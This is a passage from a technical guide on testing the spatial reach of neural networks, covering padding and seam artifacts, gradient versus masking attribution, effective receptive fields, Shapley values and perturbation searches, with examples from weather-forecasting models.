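Filling with the dataset mean can cause the same problem if the program has already subtracted the mean, because the fill then equals the padding.

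Another experiment by Kayhan and van Gemert, and a repeat of it by Lin and colleagues, show how much the effect of zeros depends on what surrounds them. The network had to decide whether a red square was to the left or right of a green one. During training, one arrangement always appeared in the upper half of the image and the other in the lower half. With ordinary zero padding, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 8.4% when the test images swapped the halves, so the network had relied on height. With a wider band of zeros, accuracy was 89.7% whether or not the halves were swapped, which suggested that wider padding had stopped the network from relying on height.

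But the background was black, so the zeros blended into it. When Lin and colleagues used a grey background, the zeros marked the edge, and the network with wider padding scored 100% on images like those in training but only 4.8% after the swap. Similarly, a zero-filled patch may create a strong false edge in a bright region and none in a dark one.

These experiments changed the background of the whole image, so they can't show how strong the effect is for a small patch. A zero patch also matches the padding exactly only in the first layer. After that, the middle of a large zero patch contains whatever constants the layer added, while the next layer's padding is zero again. A strip of zeros across the whole grid looks more like a border than a small square does.

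The earlier check with two fills can detect this problem if one of the fills, such as a constant half a standard deviation above the mean, differs clearly from the padding value.

### Tile edges and map seams

When software processes a large image in tiles, each tile edge is a border inside the scene, where padding replaces real content. To avoid errors from this padding, Buglakova and colleagues overlapped their tiles and discarded an outer margin whose width depends on the receptive field. With a receptive field of r = 35, a 256-wide tile loses 17 columns on each side and keeps 222.

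Some programs average the overlapping outputs instead. If only one of two overlapping tiles contains the patch, the response in the overlap appears at half its true strength. Tiling also prevents any response in tiles that don't contain the patch, so a blank region in those tiles is not evidence about the network's reach. The tester should run the patch and its whole footprint in a single tile if memory allows.

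Global maps have a different problem, because distance on the array can differ from distance in the world. On a map with 360 columns, one for each degree of longitude, the first and last columns are neighbours on Earth but 359 columns apart on the array. The correct separation between columns i and j is

d = min(|i − j|, 360 − |i − j|)

If the patch is at column 2 and the response is at column 355, they are 353 columns apart in the array but only 7 apart on the globe. Using the array distance would make a local response look like a connection across the globe. Array distance is also misleading at the poles, where a path straight over the pole from column 10 continues down column 190.

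*Community Research Earth Digital Intelligence Twin (CREDIT)* (2024) reports that its weather models produced an artificial break at the seam unless they used circular padding. It also pads across the poles with rotated and reflected values, which improved forecasts at every lead time compared with simple reflection. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) describes replacing zero padding with circular padding in the decoder for the same reason. A tester should therefore check the padding in both the encoder and the decoder.

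The tester also has to mask the input before padding it when the padding copies values from the input. The model in *Physics-Guided Dual Decoding and Spectral Supervision for Global 3D Hydrometeor Prediction* (2026) copies 48 columns from each side of the map to the other before the first layer, which widens the grid from 360 to 456 columns. If the tester masks a patch near the seam after this step, the copy on the other side will still contain the original values.

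Circular padding doesn't remove every seam, because position encodings can have one too. In *OneCanvas* (2026), a model receives a panoramic scene in which +179° and −179° are at opposite ends of the position index. The researchers kept two objects fixed and rotated the panorama so that the seam lay either between them or elsewhere. The model's errors in estimating the distance between the objects rose mainly when the seam separated two objects that were close together. Being near the seam wasn't enough. Input coordinates can also have a seam. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) describes the outputs of SINR and SatCLIP, two networks that turn coordinates into features, as continuous across the 180° meridian, but excludes measurements that cross it for three other networks.

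Some models avoid the latitude-longitude grid by dividing the globe into six square faces, which creates seams between them. *StretchCast* (2026) followed a forecast typhoon across one of these seams and found no visible break. This is a useful check on the forecast, but it could miss a small loss of influence across the seam. Masking a patch on one side and measuring the response on the other would test for that loss more directly.

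Other grids wrap in only one direction. The simulation in *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) uses circular padding on the left and right, zeros at the top and repeated edge values at the bottom, to match the physical conditions on each side. Distances on this grid should wrap horizontally but not vertically.

### Controls for border effects

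| Control | If the distant response stays the same | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Move the scene and patch together | distance from the border has little effect | the border or position information contributes |
| Surround the grid with real content | padding isn't the cause | padding contributes, or the larger grid changed a global operation |
| Change the padding rule | the response doesn't depend on that rule | padding contributes, or the unfamiliar values disrupted the network |
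| Rotate a periodic field and its patch | the seam isn't the cause | the network has a seam or uses absolute position |
| Discard an edge margin | the response includes outputs that never read padding | the response was in exposed outputs, and may still be real |

To move the scene and patch together, the tester cuts two windows from a larger field, with the second starting, for example, 16 cells further right. The shift should be a multiple of the network's total stride. The tester masks the same part of the scene in both windows and compares the differences at the same places in the scene. Repeating this with several shifts shows how the response changes with distance from the border, much as Islam and colleagues did for accuracy. Each shift also adds content on one side of the window and removes it from the other, and a network with a long reach may respond to that too.

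Enlarging the grid tests padding more directly. With twenty 3-wide layers, adding 20 cells of real content on each side of a 64-wide grid puts padding beyond the reach of all the original columns. If the network has strides, the number of cells added to each side should be a multiple of the total stride. Lin and colleagues warn that uneven padding in stride-2 layers can still shift the features, so the tester has to check that the two outputs line up before comparing them. If the network normalizes across the grid, the tester should reuse the statistics from the smaller input. A transformer with learned positions may need new position values for the larger grid, which makes this control harder to interpret.

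Changing the padding rule is easy, but it gives a trained network unfamiliar values at the edge of every padded layer. Some networks still work well after the change. When Alsallakh and colleagues switched the traffic-light detector from zero padding to mirror padding, which reflects the values at the edge, it could detect lights in its former blind spots even before retraining. To check for disruption, the tester can compare the unmasked outputs under the two rules. If they differ greatly across the grid, a change in the difference image may show only that the network no longer works properly.

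Retraining with the new padding avoids this problem but produces a different network. When Kamb and Ganguli trained a handwritten-digit generator with circular padding, its outputs looked more like textures and less like separate digits. The original network might therefore rely on the border in a way the retrained one can't.

On a periodic domain, circular padding removes the artificial edge. If a network uses it in every layer and has no absolute position information, shifting the input circularly by a multiple of the total stride should shift the output by the same distance, to within the noise floor. If it doesn't, a layer may still use zero padding. On a domain that isn't periodic, circular padding wrongly treats opposite edges as neighbours. In Kayhan and van Gemert's test with red and green squares, the network with circular padding reached only 73.7% accuracy, which they attributed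 to content wrapping to the other side.

Discarding an edge margin requires no change to the network. With stride 1, the tester removes the outer (r − 1)/2 cells from each side of the difference image. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) found that a group of units that seemed to respond strongly to every stimulus disappeared when it sampled only the centre of each feature map. The paper kept the edges in its main analysis because padding effects are part of the network's normal operation. A tester should report the reach with and without the margin, and the share of the grid removed. With the 41-wide receptive field in the earlier example, the margin takes up 86% of a 64 by 64 grid, so enlarging the grid is the better control if more data is available.

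## How masking compares with gradient-based attribution

Masking makes a definite change to the input, whereas gradients measure the response to a vanishingly small change. A gradient map is the derivative of one chosen output with respect to every input position. A value of 0.3 at a cell means that a small increase in that cell's input raises the output by 0.3 times that increase. Backpropagation computes the whole map in one backward pass.

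The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives, where J(i, q) is the derivative of output q with respect to input cell i. If each row is an input and each column an output, as in the table of D(p, q) values, a gradient map is one column, so it corresponds to an occlusion map rather than a difference image.

A gradient map shows where the influence comes from, as in the earlier smoke example. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) computes these maps for GraphDOP, a forecasting network that learns directly from weather observations. The maps are for the surface pressure over Ireland on 8 November 2022, when the former Hurricane Martin arrived. The most important satellite readings lay slightly west of Ireland for a forecast made one day ahead, and further west for forecasts made two and three days ahead.

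The gradient calculation closest to a difference image is the Jacobian-vector product, a forward calculation that gives the change in every output for one small change to the input. Laloyaux and colleagues explain that weather forecasters already use forward and backward calculations on physics-based models. They call the forward version the tangent linear model and the backward version the adjoint.

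Which method takes less computation depends on how many output cells the tester examines and how finely they divide the input. On a 256 by 256 grid, masking each 16 by 16 patch in turn takes 257 runs, including one on the original input, and shows each patch's effect on every output cell. A gradient map for one output cell takes a single backward pass, but maps for all of them take 65,536. Those maps show the effect of individual input cells. Masking would take 65,536 runs, plus the original, to show the same detail.

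In a strictly local network, the tester can combine tests if the regions they involve don't overlap. With stride 1 and r = 35, a 16-wide patch can affect 16 + 34 = 50 positions along an axis, so patches that start 64 cells apart never affect the same output. One run can mask 16 patches, and 16 runs cover the grid. One backward pass can handle outputs 35 cells apart, which reduces the number of passes from 65,536 to 35 × 35 = 1,225 if the grid doesn't wrap around. A single global operation, such as instance normalization, invalidates both shortcuts.

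Adding outputs together before the backward pass takes even less compute, but it gives the gradient of the sum, in which opposite effects cancel. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a review of methods for explaining weather and climate networks, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn that such sums can hide finer structure.

### When a gradient predicts the difference image

For a small change, the difference image is approximately the Jacobian times the change:

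D(q) ≈ Σ J(i, q) × (x_i − c_i)

Here c_i is again the fill. This is the earlier formula for linear networks with derivatives in place of the weights, and it is exact for those networks however large the change. For other networks, the tester can test how far the approximation holds by moving the patch only part of the way towards the fill and making that step progressively smaller.

Take y = x² at x = 1, with a fill of 0. The gradient is 2.

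| Share of the full change | Actual D | Predicted D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.02 | 0.995 |

The ratio approaches 1, so the gradient is correct, but it overestimates the effect of the full mask by a factor of two. If the ratio settles at some other value, the code probably contains an error, such as an operation that blocks the backward pass. Rounding error can also distort the ratio if the step is too small. If the output changes by only 10⁻⁶ and the rounding error is 10⁻⁷, the ratio may be wrong by 10%.

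Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, ran this test on GraphCast, a weather model that passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh. With a step of 10⁻⁴, the actual and predicted changes in temperature and humidity nearly matched at individual grid points. They also checked the forward calculation against the backward one, using an identity that must hold for any two vectors δ and λ:

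⟨Jδ, λ⟩ = ⟨δ, Jᵀλ⟩

Each row of J corresponds to one output, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors cell by cell and adding up the products. In double precision, the two sides agreed to 15 digits. Both checks confirm that the derivatives describe the network correctly, but they don't test whether the network is accurate about the atmosphere.

In a test of reach, the tester should calculate the ratio separately at each distance. A ratio calculated over the whole grid depends almost entirely on the strong response near the patch, so it could be close to 1 even if the gradient predicted the distant response badly.

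### The effective receptive field

Researchers usually estimate the effective receptive field from gradients. Luo and colleagues derived its shape for a stack of convolutions. The simplest case is one-dimensional. Suppose each of 20 layers has the kernel (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). At every layer, influence moves one cell left, stays put or moves one cell right, with a weight of ⅓ for each.

The gradient for an input t cells away adds up all the routes that cover that distance, each weighted by ⅓ for every layer. This equals the probability that 20 random steps of −1, 0 or +1 add up to t. One step has a variance of (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = ⅔. The variances of independent steps add, so 20 steps have a variance of 13.3 and a standard deviation of √13.3, or about 3.7 cells. For n layers with uniform kernels k cells wide, the formula is

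standard deviation = √(n × (k² − 1) / 12)

The architecture allows influence from 20 cells away on each side, but more than 99.5% of it comes from within 10 cells. Only one route leads to the outermost cell, and its weight is (⅓)²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 80 layers, the allowed distance is four times as large, but the standard deviation of the influence only doubles, to 7.3 cells. In simulated networks, Luo and colleagues found that the width grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

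The derivation assumes a single channel, a stride of 1, no nonlinear steps, and the same non-negative weights in every layer. For random weights with a mean of zero, positive and negative routes cancel on average, so Luo and colleagues analysed the variance of the gradient instead. That variance has the same bell shape, with a standard deviation of 3.7 cells in this example. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of the variance, so its bell is √2 times as wide, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 cells. Extending the result to networks that set negative values to zero also requires assuming that the pattern of active units is independent of the weights and of the gradients from later layers.

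The bell curve is also less accurate at the edges than at the centre. At 20 cells it gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundred times the exact value, and at 21 cells it is still positive, although no influence is possible there. So 3.7 is a reasonable guide to where most of the influence comes from in an untrained stack, but a poor guide to reach, because reach depends on the weakest detectable response.

Strides and dilated kernels widen the effective receptive field, and skip connections narrow it. Training can also widen it. Luo and colleagues trained a network with a theoretical receptive field of 505 pixels to label street scenes. Its effective receptive field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. In a photograph classifier, the effective field also grew but didn't fill the 32-pixel image, although the theoretical field was 74 pixels. When GraphDOP forecast temperature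 on the island of Kerguelen, the satellite readings with nonzero gradients lay between 32°S and 74°S early in training, and between 18°S and the South Pole at the end.

GREMLIN, a convolutional network, is an exception. It estimates radar images from satellite and lightning data for forecasters to use where radar coverage is poor. In *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller (2020) estimated its effective receptive field with a method based on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added. The field was most spread out before training, contracted towards the centre early in training, then widened somewhat by the end. At every stage it was smaller than 53 by 53 cells (about 160 km across), and its strongest part was much smaller. The estimates varied with the weather,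 the output cell and the random seed, but Hilburn and colleagues saw the same trend in many repetitions.

Hilburn and colleagues also found that GREMLIN relied on different regions for different inputs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output's value among the inputs by working backward through the layers. Near lightning, the network relied on the cells where lightning had occurred, even in the three infrared channels. When they set the lightning channel to zero, the relevance moved to places where the infrared values changed sharply. Masking one channel can therefore change which parts of the other channels matter, and a gradient map of the original input wouldn't reveal this.

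### Where gradients and masks disagree

Suppose y = min(1, x) and x = 2. Small changes to x leave y at 1, so the gradient is 0, but masking x with a fill of 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. The output is saturated, meaning that it depends on the input but has reached a level where small changes to the input have no effect.

Saturation is common in classifiers because they convert scores into probabilities. In a two-class classifier, a score of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995. The derivative of the probability with respect to the score is then only 0.00005, even though masking the object might lower the score to 0 and the probability to 0.5. Taking the gradient of the score instead avoids this problem, but units inside the network can still be saturated.

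A gradient can also overstate how strongly an output depends on an input. If y = 0.01 × sin(1000x), the gradient at x = 0 is 10, but y always lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so no change to x can move it more than 0.01 from its starting value of 0. A distant spot on a gradient map could have the same cause, in which case no mask would produce a response larger than 0.01 there.

SmoothGrad's averaging largely corrects the second error. With noise of standard deviation 0.003 added to x, the average gradient of the sine function falls from 10 to about 0.1. Averaging helps less with saturation. For y = min(1, x) at x = 2, noise of standard deviation 0.5 moves x below 1 only 2% of the time, so the average gradient is 0.02.

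Unlike masking results, gradients don't depend on a fill, but they depend on the input's units. To compare variables, the tester can multiply each gradient by that variable's standard deviation. This approximates the effect of a typical change in that variable, provided the network responds roughly in proportion to changes of that size.

Attribution methods often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Low agreement doesn't show which method is wrong, because the methods may be measuring different quantities.

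### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients combines the two approaches. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the original x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here f is a single output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the original input. For y = min(1, x) with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½ and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, the same as the masking result. In practice, software estimates the integral from gradients at a limited number of points, such as 50.

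The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), apart from errors in estimating the integral. If the baseline is the masked input, x and x′ are identical outside the patch, so every attribution there is zero, and the attributions inside the patch add up to D at the chosen output. A tester who has found a distant response to a 32-wide patch can use these attributions to see which cells in the patch account for the response, without making the patch smaller.

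The path determines how credit is divided among the cells. If y = a × b and both inputs change from 0 to 1, the straight path gives each input ½. Changing a first and then b gives all the credit to b, because y stays at 0 until b changes. Masking either input alone lowers y by 1, so the two masking results add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients can also credit redundant inputs that masking one at a time misses. For y = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1 and a baseline of 0 for both, each input gets ½, although masking either one leaves y unchanged.

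Many users set the baseline to zero or the mean across the whole input, and this choice changes what the attributions mean. Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues on a network that estimates the global average temperature from a map. The attributions covered broad areas of the tropics and subtropics when the baseline was 0°C. When it was the 1850–1880 average, they highlighted the land and mid-latitude oceans, the regions that made 2022 warmer than that period. The inputs between the baseline and the original can also be physically impossible, and the gradients there may be misleading.

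A simpler method multiplies each input cell by its gradient, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of setting that cell to zero. One backward pass therefore produces an approximate occlusion map for single cells. This map can look nothing like the plain gradient map. In an experiment on a network with three inputs and three outputs, Higgs and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two kinds of attribution when they kept the signs of the values.

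Some gradient-based maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output. Plain gradient maps changed clearly, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, changed little and still outlined the objects, much as a simple edge detector would. A tester can run the same check on any attribution method, and it is similar to the untrained-network control for masking matrices. Maps multiplied by the input need particular care, because shapes in the input can show through even when the gradients are random.

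### Comparing gradients with known physics

A gradient map can describe a network correctly even when the network has learned the wrong dependence. Researchers can detect this by comparing the map with the same derivatives computed from the governing equations of a physics-based model.

Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution loops around one of two lobes and switches between them unpredictably. They trained a small network to forecast the system's state a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. They compared the network's gradients with the exact derivatives at 500 points. The forecasts were most accurate in the stable parts of the lobes and least accurate in the unstable region between them, but the agreement between gradients and derivatives followed the opposite pattern.

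They attribute this to errors growing slowly in the stable parts, which lets a network forecast well there with many different patterns of dependence. Their measure of agreement may also contribute. In the unstable region, the system responds far more strongly to a change in one direction than to changes in the others, so a network that captures that direction scores well even if it handles the others poorly. Either way, a low forecast error is weak evidence about which dependences produced it.

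Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a gridded problem, the circulation of a fluid heated from below, in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They trained four networks on the same simulations and measured how the average temperature in a small target region depended on the temperature and flow 20 steps earlier. An adjoint of the same simulation gave the correct gradient map.

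| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average relative error of gradient map | Average cosine similarity to correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

The cosine similarity is 1 when two maps have the same pattern, whatever their overall strength. Three of the networks had an average relative error above 1, which is worse than a blank map would score. Swin Transformer had the second-best forecasts, but its map showed a continuous band of influence as patches of opposite sign. The map also exaggerated the sensitivity near the target and showed little along much of the path that the influence actually took, so an estimate of reach based on it would have been too low.

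Chen and colleagues also disturbed the starting state by finite amounts. Each network's gradients predicted that network's response well, but the response differed from the simulation's, so the error came from what the networks had learned, not from the gradient method. Masking could provide a similar test by applying the same mask to the inputs of a network and a simulator and comparing the two difference images. This would not require an adjoint.

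For weather models, the evidence is mixed. Tian and colleagues compared the gradients of GraphCast and NeuralGCM with those of MPAS-A, a conventional model. They made a small change to the west–east wind at one point in the core of a jet stream and followed its effect for six hours. The effect spread downstream in both GraphCast and MPAS-A, but GraphCast, unlike MPAS-A, also kept a strong response at the original point.

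The backward calculation showed the same fault. GraphCast's temperature forecast at that point depended on earlier temperatures only at the point itself, while MPAS-A showed a wave-like pattern of sensitivity upstream. Sensitivity to wind had a similar upstream pattern in both models, but GraphCast's sensitivity to humidity was about ten times too strong compared with MPAS-A's. NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional model of air flow with learned components for processes such as cloud formation, had more realistic upstream patterns but unexplained noise at various heights. Higgs and colleagues report that a 2026 paper by the same researchers reached the same conclusions.

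GraphCast predicts a change and adds it to the current state, so the disturbance can carry over into the forecast, just as the fill of a masked patch can. This may explain the response at the original point.

Tian and colleagues studied only one date and one location, and their MPAS-A adjoint leaves out processes such as convection and radiation, which could account for some of the difference in humidity. Chen and colleagues add that comparing two separately built models does not separate faults in the gradients from differences in resolution and in the processes each model represents. Their own benchmark avoids this problem because the networks learned from the same simulation that supplied the reference.

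Other comparisons are more favourable. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of the cyclone Xynthia in which a neural network and a conventional adjoint identified the same narrow band of moisture as the main influence on the storm's strength. Neural-network and conventional adjoints had correlations of 0.7 or more in over 100 cases, according to slides from a workshop at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unexplained, and a correlation over a whole map may be a poor measure of agreement on weak influence at a distance.

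### Measuring range in graph networks

Graph networks process nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms in a molecule, and measure distance as the number of edges on the shortest path. *Reachability Is Not Enough* (Bianchi, 2026) uses gradients to measure how far influence extends in a trained graph network. The influence of node u on the output at node v is the size of that output's gradient with respect to u's features. Dividing by the total over all nodes gives each node's share, and adding the shares at each distance gives a profile of influence by distance from v.

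The realized range R_q is the smallest radius that contains a fraction q of the influence. If the shares at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, then R_90 is 2. R_90 resembles the radius that contains 90% of the total difference around a masked patch, but it measures where one output's information comes from. For inputs that can't change by small amounts, such as categories, Bianchi replaces one permitted value with another and records the change in the output, which is a form of masking.

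Bianchi's analysis leads to the same square-root law as the effective receptive field. If each update averages over neighbouring nodes, influence moves back and forth and typically spreads only about √T edges in T updates, so doubling the range takes roughly four times as many updates. For example, if a process run to completion depended mainly on routes about 100 steps long, its range would be about 10 edges. Stopping it after 20 updates would reduce the range to about 4.5 edges.

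The law depends on non-negative weights. For Chebyshev filters, which combine positive and negative contributions, the number of updates needed grows nearly in proportion to the range. This suggests that a trained convolutional network, whose weights can have either sign, could also carry influence further than the estimate for uniform kernels.

Bianchi compares the measured profile with the profile that the task requires, because a longer range helps only if the extra influence comes from useful places. In one test task, the network must copy a label from a marked node and ignore three others with unrelated labels. A network that copied from the wrong node at the right distance would still have the correct profile, but changing the label at each of the four nodes in turn would reveal the mistake. Across the test tasks, networks whose architectures allowed similar distances used distant information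 very differently, and some with a low average error still failed at long range.

### Choosing a method

| To find out | Use |
|---|---|
| where the influence of one input region goes | a difference image |
| which inputs affect one output | a gradient map, then masks to check it |
| how a tiny input error affects the whole output | a Jacobian-vector product |
| which cells in a patch caused a response | integrated gradients, with the masked input as baseline |
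| how wide the influence on an output typically is | gradient maps averaged over many inputs, using absolute values |
| whether the dependence is physically correct | the same test on a trusted physical model |

Gradients are most useful for choosing which regions to mask. A tester who suspects a distant dependence can compute gradient maps for a few outputs and mask the distant regions that stand out. The tester should also mask several regions that look blank on the map, because saturation can hide a strong dependence. If a region has a large gradient but masking it has little effect, the shrinking-step test can show whether the response is real but limited to tiny changes.

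Masking is the better choice when the tester can run the network but cannot access its internal calculations, or when part of the software has no useful derivative. For example, rounding to the nearest whole number has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, although a large enough change to the input still alters the result.

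## Testing whether the distant input is needed

A blank difference image doesn't prove that a network ignores the masked patch, because another part of the input may supply the same information. For example, if y = max(a, b) and two distant cells a and b both equal 1, replacing either with 0 leaves y at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0. Masking the cells only one at a time would make both seem irrelevant, although together they completely determine the output.

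Gradients can miss the same kind of dependence. In the earlier example, y = min(1, a + b), both gradients are zero when a = b = 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes this problem for a small network of this kind.

### Why redundancy is common

Neighbouring cells usually have similar values, so either can often replace the other. If a = 1 and b = 0.95, masking a lowers max(a, b) by only 0.05, while masking both lowers it by 1.

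Correlation can also lead a network to ignore a useful cell. Suppose a and b each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.95, and the correct output is a. A network that ignores a and returns 0.95 × b still explains 0.95², or 90%, of the variance. Masking a gives a blank difference image, which is correct because this network doesn't use a. To tell this case from the previous one, the tester masks b alone. This network's output changes strongly, while the output of the network that takes the larger value doesn't change at all.

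Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) studied how correlation between input cells affects attributions, using synthetic maps modelled on sea surface temperatures (*The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*). They designed the function that the networks had to learn, so they knew the correct attributions. As they strengthened the correlation, the attributions varied much more from one trained network to another. Their results suggest that the networks had learned very different patterns to solve the same task.

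Attributions for blocks of neighbouring cells varied much less than attributions for single cells, which is another reason to mask a patch rather than one cell. But the choice of blocks matters, because in earlier work on a network that predicts coastal fog, different groupings could lead to opposite explanations of what the network was doing. Krell and colleagues also point out that climate variables can be correlated over long distances, so the cells that can substitute for a patch may not be next to it.

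Photographs contain redundancy too. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divided each image into 49 patches and looked for the smallest sets of patches from which a classifier could still recognize it. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) found that about 30% of 5,000 photographs had more than one such set, even when the sets could share at most one patch. Each set alone gave at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence.

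A region is sufficient if the network can produce its answer from that region alone, and necessary if the answer changes without it. In the example with max(a, b), each cell is sufficient and neither is necessary. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) separated the two kinds of region in photographs and found that the pattern differs between classifiers. A tester therefore can't assume that networks performing the same task have the same redundancy.

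### Masking regions together

The direct way to find redundancy is to mask several regions at once. A 64 by 64 grid contains 64 non-overlapping 8 by 8 patches. Testing each patch alone takes 64 masked runs, every pair 2,016, and every group of three 41,664. Testing every combination would take 2⁶⁴ runs, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The tester can reduce the number of runs by masking each patch only with the regions most strongly correlated with it in the data.

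Another option is to choose one output cell and mask everything beyond a set radius around it, which removes all the distant substitutes at once. Repeating the test with larger radii shows how much of the surroundings the network needs to reproduce its original output at that cell. Each run is useful for only one output cell, or a few close together, so testing 100 cells at six radii takes 600 masked runs.

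This test hides far more of the input than a small patch does. A disc with a radius of 10 cells covers about 314 cells, so masking everything outside it replaces 92% of a 64 by 64 grid. The experiments on missingness bias showed that a network may respond to such a large mask rather than to the loss of information. The tester can instead fill the outer region with content from one other sample, then from another, and compare the results. If the chosen output is the same both times, the distant content has little effect on it in those cases.

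Masking everything beyond a radius can still miss redundancy between near and distant cells. Suppose a is 5 cells from the output, b is 30 cells away, both are 1, and the output is again max(a, b). Masking everything beyond 10 cells removes b, but a keeps the output at 1. This shows that the network doesn't need b when a is present. To find out whether the network responds to b at all, the tester can mask a in both runs and b in only one. The output is then 1 with b and 0 without it.

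### Shapley averaging

Shapley values divide the effect of a joint mask among the regions. The tester masks the regions one after another and records how much the output changes at each step. A region's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For max(a, b), masking a first changes nothing, and masking b next changes the output by 1. In the reverse order, the change of 1 comes from masking a. Each cell has a Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the joint effect.

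As *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) explains, this method recognizes that a region may matter differently depending on which other regions are present. But the average doesn't show what kind of dependence produced it. Three different functions give the same Shapley values when a = b = 1 and the fill is 0:

| Output | Mask a alone | Mask b alone | Mask both | Shapley value of each |
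|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the cells can replace each other; in the second, they contribute separately; and in the third, the output requires both. The tester should therefore report the single and joint results alongside the Shapley values.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes one run for every combination of regions. A tester might divide the grid into eight large areas, which takes 256 runs and is practical for many networks. With 64 patches, the tester has to sample random orders. Each order needs 63 new runs, so 100 orders take about 6,300. In the max(a, b) example, a cell's change is 0 in half the orders and 1 in the other half, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders. This sampling error can be much larger than the noise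 floor, so Shapley values are a poor way to look for a very weak distant response.

Better estimators need fewer runs. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) includes a comparison with a budget of 10,000 runs and considers models that take 0.001 to 1 second per run. At those speeds, 10,000 runs take from 10 seconds to nearly three hours. When the output is a grid, the same runs give Shapley values for every output cell, so the tester can plot an averaged difference image for each patch.

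Another problem is that the result depends heavily on how the network handles inputs with large missing areas. If the tester masks patches in a random order, then on average they have already masked half of the other patches before they mask a given one.

### Searching for the most influential change

A fixed fill tests only one change to the patch. A searched perturbation is the change, within a set size limit, that most affects a chosen distant output. The search starts with a small random change to the patch. It uses gradients to find how each cell should change to increase the effect on that output, adjusts the patch and repeats, keeping every change within the limit.

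A search can reveal a route that an ordinary mask misses. In the earlier example, the cells of an 8 by 8 patch had weak effects of random sign, so raising every cell by one unit typically moved the distant output too little to detect. A search would raise the cells with positive effects and lower the others, so all 64 effects would add up and move the output by 0.00064, well above the noise floor.

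Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, applied this idea to networks that label every pixel of a photograph. They searched for changes confined to small regions and found that these could alter the labels of objects elsewhere in the image. Networks that used more context were more accurate on ordinary photographs but more vulnerable to these changes than a plain convolutional network. Nakka and Salzmann attribute this vulnerability to larger receptive fields, which let a change affect more distant parts of the image.

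In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of 12 typhoons by FuXi, a weather forecasting network. For each typhoon, they searched for the change to the starting temperatures and winds that would most alter the forecast around the storm five days later. They allowed changes anywhere in a large area of East Asia and the western Pacific, and limited the size of the changes to about the typical error in the starting data.

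For Typhoon Chanthu, the resulting pattern extended more than 2,000 km from the storm and moved the storm's forecast position by over 1,400 km. Pu and colleagues also put the patterns found by the search into a physics-based model. In both models, these patterns had a larger effect than random changes of the same size. The random changes were a fairly weak comparison because they had no spatial structure, but the patterns also had a larger effect than errors taken from real 36-hour forecasts. The agreement between the models suggests that the network's response was physically plausible.

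How far the pattern extended from the storm depended on the settings and the typhoon. With a quarter of the usual size limit, the pattern for Chanthu stayed mostly within about 600 km of the storm, and the track moved by less than 400 km. A search for the greatest effect after 24 hours also produced a pattern concentrated near the centre. The changes for Chan-hom were mainly near its core, while those for Maysak extended beyond 2,000 km.

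For three of the typhoons, Pu and colleagues then changed the storm's core, its near surroundings and the more distant area separately. Changing any one region moved the track much less than changing all three together, so the distant changes alone don't explain the 1,400 km shift. Testing only one region at a time would have missed much of the combined effect. The forecasts also covered five days, so they don't show how far influence travels in one step of the network.

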